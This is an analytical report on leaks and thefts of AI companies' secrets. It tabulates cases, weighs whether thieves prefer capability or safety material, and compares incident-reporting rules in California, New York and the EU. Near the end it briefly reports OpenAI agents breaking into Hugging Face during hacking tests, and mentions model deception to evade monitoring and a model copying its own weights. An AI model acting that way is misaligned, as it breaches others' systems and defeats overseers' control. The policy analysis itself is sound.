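The grades in the table apply only to the claim that the listed material left its owner's control. Mercor admitted a break-in, for example, but the loss of its customers' data is only alleged. "Insider" covers employees and anyone else the owner had given access, such as the researcher who apparently shared LLaMA. Scale AI's suit against Mercor and the April 2026 injunction between two data suppliers share a row because they may be the same dispute.

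The table omits thefts from companies that Google did not name. It also omits xAI's use of OpenAI's answers, because Musk did not describe those answers in his reported admission. It includes a DeepSeek database containing users' chats and access keys, which the security firm Wiz found open to anyone on the internet in January 2025.

| Case | Material | Route | Grade | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
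| Levandowski, Waymo, 2017 | Self-driving car files | Insider | Proved, for one document | Capability |
| Zhang, Apple, 2018 | Self-driving car project | Insider | Proved | Capability |
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | AI infrastructure | Insider | Proved | Capability |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Source code and image models | Intrusion | Admitted, for the code | Capability |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Discussion of its technology | Intrusion | Press | Capability |
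| Bing's instructions, 2023 | System prompt | Exposure | Admitted | Mixed |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Insider | Admitted | Capability |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Email and source code | Intrusion | Admitted | Neither |
| Miqu, 2024 | Weights | Insider | Admitted | Capability |
| Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Disputed | Insider | Alleged | Neither |
| OpenAI's safety decisions, 2024 and 2026 | Memos and staff accounts | Insider | Press | Neither |
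| DeepSeek's database, 2025 | Chats and access keys | Exposure | Press | Neither |
| Scale AI's contractor documents, 2025 | Red-teaming instructions | Exposure | Press | Safety |
| Surge AI's guidance, 2025 | Safety rules | Exposure | Admitted | Safety |
| Surge AI's website list, 2025 | Sources for training data | Exposure | Press | Capability |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Behaviour rules | Unknown | Admitted | Safety |
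| Meta's contractor guidelines, 2025 | Rules on child sexual exploitation | Unknown | Press | Safety |
| Li, xAI, 2025 | Source code | Insider | Admitted | Capability |
| Fraiture and others, xAI, 2025 | Infrastructure code and know-how | Insider | Alleged | Capability |
| Scale AI against Mercor, 2025 | Customer strategy and other documents | Insider | Alleged | Neither |
| Yue, X, 2025 | Code for a social network | Insider | Alleged | Neither |
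| Claude's character document, 2025 | Behaviour rules | Exposure | Admitted | Safety |
| Claude Mythos draft, 2026 | Finding about a model's dangers | Exposure | Admitted | Safety |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Product code with safety checks | Exposure | Admitted | Mixed |
| Mercor's customers, 2026 | Training data and safety labels | Supplier | Alleged | Mixed |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Use of the model | Supplier | Press | Capability |
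| Engineers accused over Iran, 2026 | Processor designs, apparently for phones | Insider | Alleged | Neither |
| Apple against OpenAI, 2026 | Consumer hardware | Insider | Alleged | Neither |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Undescribed datasets | Intrusion | Admitted | Neither |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Weights and datasets | Intrusion | Admitted | Capability |
| Cursor, 2026 | Session records and old code | Supplier | Admitted | Capability |
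| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, since 2024 | Answers from US models | Copying | Admitted | Capability |
| Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, 2025–26 | Answers from US models | Copying | Government | Capability |

Restricting the count to cases that a court has proved or the victim has admitted leaves the ratio unchanged, at five to two:

| | Capability | Safety | Mixed | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
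| All cases | 15 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| Proved or admitted | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

Capability cases outnumber safety cases however the mixed cases are counted. If the mixed cases all count as safety, capability leads by 15 to 9 overall and by 10 to 6 among the proved or admitted cases. If they all count as capability, it leads by 18 to 6 overall and by 12 to 4 among the proved or admitted cases.

Other choices affect the counts more. The proved or admitted group includes two cases about self-driving cars, in one of which the engineer pleaded guilty over a single progress report. It also includes the case against Li, in which the company that "admits" the loss is suing over it. Without these three, capability leads by only seven to four, or seven to six if the mixed cases count as safety. But giving each of the six Chinese companies accused of distillation its own row would raise the overall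 capability count from 15 to 19.

Capability and safety cases differ much more in how the information got out than in number. In 23 cases, somebody broke in, misused access, went through a supplier or copied a model's answers. Fourteen of these are coded as capability, one as mixed and eight as neither, with none purely about safety. Of the eight exposures, four concern safety, two are mixed and one concerns capability. The other two safety cases are the Meta documents, whose source is unknown.

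Accidental exposures give a rough idea of what gets out when no thief is selecting. They differ from the known thefts, which suggests that thieves do select. The comparison is imperfect because reporters can easily turn a document about chatbot behaviour into a story but may ignore a misplaced file of network settings. A model can also output its instructions to a user, but not its weights.

### Do capability secrets pay better?

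A thief has good commercial reasons to prefer capability assets. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how a developer turns money into a better model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and depends on how much computation the hardware delivers per dollar. The function f_a converts those operations into performance and depends on the developer's algorithms. Both improve over time, which lowers costs. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

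A stolen chip design could help a rival get more computing power per dollar, and stolen training methods could help it get more capability from that computing power. Either would give the rival a stronger model for the same money, whereas a collection of refused requests would not. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest investors to develop proprietary hardware and algorithms that widen their lead, and note that even a small lead may bring disproportionately large rewards where models compete directly.

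Customers pay for more than performance, however. A bank that wants a chatbot for its clients needs one that won't give them dangerous advice, so an AI company could profit from knowing how a competitor achieved this. A state that wanted to misuse a foreign model would have even more reason to steal the model's red-team results.

The best evidence of preference would be a thief who had access to both capability secrets and other secrets and took only one kind. A list of what a thief was looking for would also help. The closest example is the set of search terms that Google recovered from the UNC6508 hackers, but published descriptions leave out which parts of artificial intelligence the terms covered. Ding's promise to investors that he could reproduce Google's computing platform is evidence that he wanted capability secrets, but not that he passed up anything else.

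### Do thieves take whatever they can reach?

Ding stole secrets about the kind of system he worked on, and xAI accuses Li of taking the source code of the model he helped build. Each engineer's job is enough to explain the type of material involved, whatever he might have preferred from the rest of the company's files.

Ding's case could still help test whether thieves prefer capability secrets. If Google's permissions were as loose as his lawyers claimed, he could probably have opened material far from his own work, perhaps including safety research. A list of the files he opened but didn't copy would show whether he passed over any of this material, but the published accounts of the trial don't include one.

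If thieves do take what is within reach, the outcome depends on how much of each kind of secret a company holds. If a tenth of its secrets were safety knowledge and each thief picked one at random, the probability that all 14 thefts coded as capability would turn out that way is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23 percent, so the pattern would need no further explanation. If safety knowledge made up a fifth, the probability would fall to about 4 percent. The real share isn't public, and the thefts were not independent random draws, so these figures only show how much the result depends on that share.

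The access explanation also predicts that people who work on safety will take safety material. Aschenbrenner says the document he shared with outside researchers was about safety and security measures, which fits, though he also says he had removed anything confidential. A safety researcher caught with chip designs would be evidence against the access explanation and for a preference for capability secrets, while an infrastructure engineer caught with red-team results would be evidence against both.

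Thieves may also leave safety knowledge alone because developers and researchers publish much of it. This would explain why nobody has had to steal general safety techniques, but not any lack of interest in what developers keep private, such as misuse filters, red-team results and the answers to tests for dangerous abilities. Developers also publish capability research, including open-weight models, and rivals still try to obtain what the leading companies hold back. To tell whether availability or preference explains the pattern, we would need to compare thefts of unpublished safety material with thefts of equally secret capability material, and the cases in the table are too few and too poorly described for that.

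### Which thefts become public?

The public record is a filtered sample of all thefts, and the filter may treat the two kinds of material differently:

observed ratio = actual ratio × (chance that a capability theft becomes public ÷ chance that a safety theft does)

The observed ratio of capability to safety cases is 2.5, so thieves could be taking both kinds of secrets equally often if capability thefts were two and a half times as likely to come to light. That isn't a huge difference. It would have to be much larger to explain the 23 cases in which somebody took or copied material, because none of them is purely about safety.

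Trade-secret law also affects which thefts we hear about, because it only protects secrets that have economic value. An unpublished misuse filter could well qualify, since a competitor would have to spend money to build its own. But a prosecutor has to convince a jury of that value, which is easier for the design of a chip that Google uses to compete with Amazon and Microsoft.

Ding's prosecution shows how much selection can happen within one case. Of the 1,255 documents he transferred, the government presented only 105 as trade secrets. The case counts as a theft of capability secrets because of those 105, regardless of what the others contain.

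Which thefts we hear about also depends on what victims choose to disclose. The 2023 breach at OpenAI became public only because two people talked to a newspaper. Microsoft, by contrast, was a listed company and was legally required to tell investors about serious breaches. A developer whose red-team results were stolen would have a particular reason to stay silent, because attackers would learn from an announcement that a list of working attacks was in circulation. The closest precedent is the break-in at Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws, which the public learned about from former employees four years later.

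Some companies don't know what they have lost. The UNC6508 hackers were active in research networks for more than two years, and Google had logs of Ding's uploads long before anyone examined them. Slow detection affects both kinds of secrets, but perhaps not equally. A company that guards its weights and source code most closely will notice their theft soonest, and may not notice when someone copies a folder of evaluation results.

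Other companies have reasons to publicise or exaggerate losses. Doing so could help xAI win damages, Anthropic argue for chip export controls, and Google sell security services. For all three purposes, stories about valuable technology are more useful than stories about refusal rules.

Press coverage creates the opposite bias. All six safety cases became public through reporters, users or researchers, who had reasons to care about how chatbots treat children or dangerous questions. Safety material may therefore be over-represented among leaks and under-represented among lawsuits, and the table's totals combine the two.

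The best way to detect selection would be to check a record that victims and prosecutors haven't filtered, such as complete incident logs from several developers. If thefts of safety knowledge appeared much more often in those logs than in court cases, selection would explain a good part of the apparent preference for capability secrets.

### What copying through a model's answers reveals

Distillation comes closest to a natural experiment on which secrets thieves prefer. An employee's job may limit him to one department's files, but a customer can ask a model about anything and collect refusals as easily as computer programs. The accusations also came from the developers' own logs, so they weren't shaped by a prosecutor's choice of which material would persuade a jury.

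Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies list refusals among what the Chinese companies collected. This omission is the best evidence in the record that people who want to build a competing model prefer capability secrets.

This evidence has serious limits, though. The accusers wrote the lists, and both had reason to emphasise lost technology. The categories are also broad, so an entry such as "supervised fine-tuning" could cover examples of any behaviour, including refusals. The dating problems in the agencies' advisory also suggest that its compilers did not check every entry carefully.

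The way developers detect copying may also have shaped the lists. Millions of similar programming questions from linked accounts look like distillation, but a few thousand questions about explosives look like attempted misuse, so a developer's staff may block those accounts without counting the answers as copied. A careful copier would avoid questions about explosives, because if his accounts were blocked he would also lose his source of programming answers.

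A company may also want safety training without needing Claude's refusals for it. Its staff can write refusals cheaply or generate them with an open-weight model, whereas correct solutions to hard programming problems are expensive to produce. In that case, the absence of refusals from the lists would show only that they weren't worth copying, not that the company didn't care about safety. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did have Claude write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, so it was apparently willing to collect material for restraining a model when it needed that restraint.

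Anthropic could improve this evidence by letting an independent researcher classify a random sample of the more than 16 million exchanges it counted. If a sample of 1,000 contained no attempts to collect refusals, the true share would very probably be below 0.3 percent. But 0.3 percent of 16 million is 48,000 exchanges, which could be enough to teach a model to refuse. The researcher would also have to search for small clusters of these attempts, because they could be deliberate even if they are rare.

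### Missing victims

Nearly all the companies in the table are American. The French developer Mistral, which lost the miqu model, is the only European one. DeepSeek is the only Chinese one, and it mostly exposed its users' data. No case in the table involves an American company stealing from a Chinese one. China's commerce ministry says that US companies distil Chinese models, but it named no company or model in the translated statement.

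Thefts of related technology do sometimes reach court outside the United States. In July 2025, a Dutch court convicted a former engineer of ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, over files he had passed to Russia. The same year, a Shanghai court convicted 14 people over secrets about Huawei's wireless chips that had gone to a start-up founded by former Huawei employees. Neither case is in the table because neither involved an AI developer's secrets.

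Several things could explain the imbalance. Most of the leading closed models are American, so there is more to steal in the United States. Many Chinese developers release their weights, though they still have unpublished methods and data. American court filings are also easy to find and quote, and English-language reporters follow them closely.

Chinese companies may report thefts to officials without announcing them publicly. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) finds that Chinese AI firms have several reporting duties, often with short deadlines. The generative AI rules it describes concern illegal content and misuse. It leaves out China's separate rules on data and cybersecurity, which are more likely to require companies to report theft.

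Victims are missing from the table, which limits what we can conclude from it about motives. Most of the foreign parties accused in it are Chinese companies that were behind the American leaders and short of advanced chips, so they had an obvious need for capability. We can't tell from the record whether a leading American developer would take the same things from a Chinese rival.

### What companies must report

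Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research to rank ways of improving AI security. The respondents ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage. Some of the authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from several of the recommendations.

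California, New York and the European Union have each written reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models. The first two columns come from Senate Bill 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The third comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI.

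| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | For companies that sign it |
| When a theft of weights must be reported | If it "results in death or bodily injury" | The same | If the model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | Five days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
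| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public learns | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly information from 2028 | The code requires no publication of incident reports |

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the yearly summaries must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. A developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's statute applies its reporting duty to every developer of a model above that threshold, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure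 Law* (2025) describes it as a duty for large developers.

New York's legislature had first passed a broader rule. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025) describes a version in which "safety incidents" included events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, this could cover break-ins by outside attackers. Governor Kathy Hochul considered the bill too vague, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Theft of weights is the clearest example of what the amendments removed, because it can raise the risk long before anyone uses the stolen model to cause harm.

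The EU code doesn't require an injury, but it's unclear whether its five-day reporting deadline covers every model theft. The deadline applies when the involvement of a developer's model "directly or indirectly" led to a breach, and the code's examples include theft of weights and a model copying its own weights. This could cover any model theft, since a stolen model is always involved in its own theft, or only breaches that the model helped to cause. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, which explains the law behind the code, gives some support to the narrower reading. It links reporting to incidents caused by a model's development or use, and deals separately with model theft as something developers should protect against.

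The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, but they can still have a duty to report because the AI Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies somewhat less reluctant to file one.

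If these rules had been in force throughout, the state laws would not have required a report of any theft in the table. No public account links a loss of weights to a death or injury. Most of the lost models were also too small to meet the laws' compute threshold. Training the largest LLaMA model took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, less than one percent of that threshold. Ding's documents, Li's source code, the messages in OpenAI's forum and the answers copied from Claude contained no weights.

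The one possible exception is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. Both state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They exclude deception in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applied.

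The same incident appears to be reportable within five days under the EU code, because OpenAI's models directly caused a cyberattack. It is less clear whether the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos is reportable, since the outsiders apparently did nothing harmful with it. Any reports would have gone to the AI Office, so the public might still have learned nothing.

None of these rules requires a company to report the theft of training methods, chip designs or red-team results merely because someone took them. Representative Khanna's questions to five developers in September 2026 were also about weights. Better official records may therefore reveal more weight thefts without revealing more thefts of safety knowledge.

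Auditors could fill part of this gap. Brundage and colleagues want them to look at a company's security as a whole, return after serious incidents, and in some cases give regulators the full findings and the public a shorter version. An auditor with access to a developer's incident log could count the thefts of each kind, including those the developer had no duty to report.
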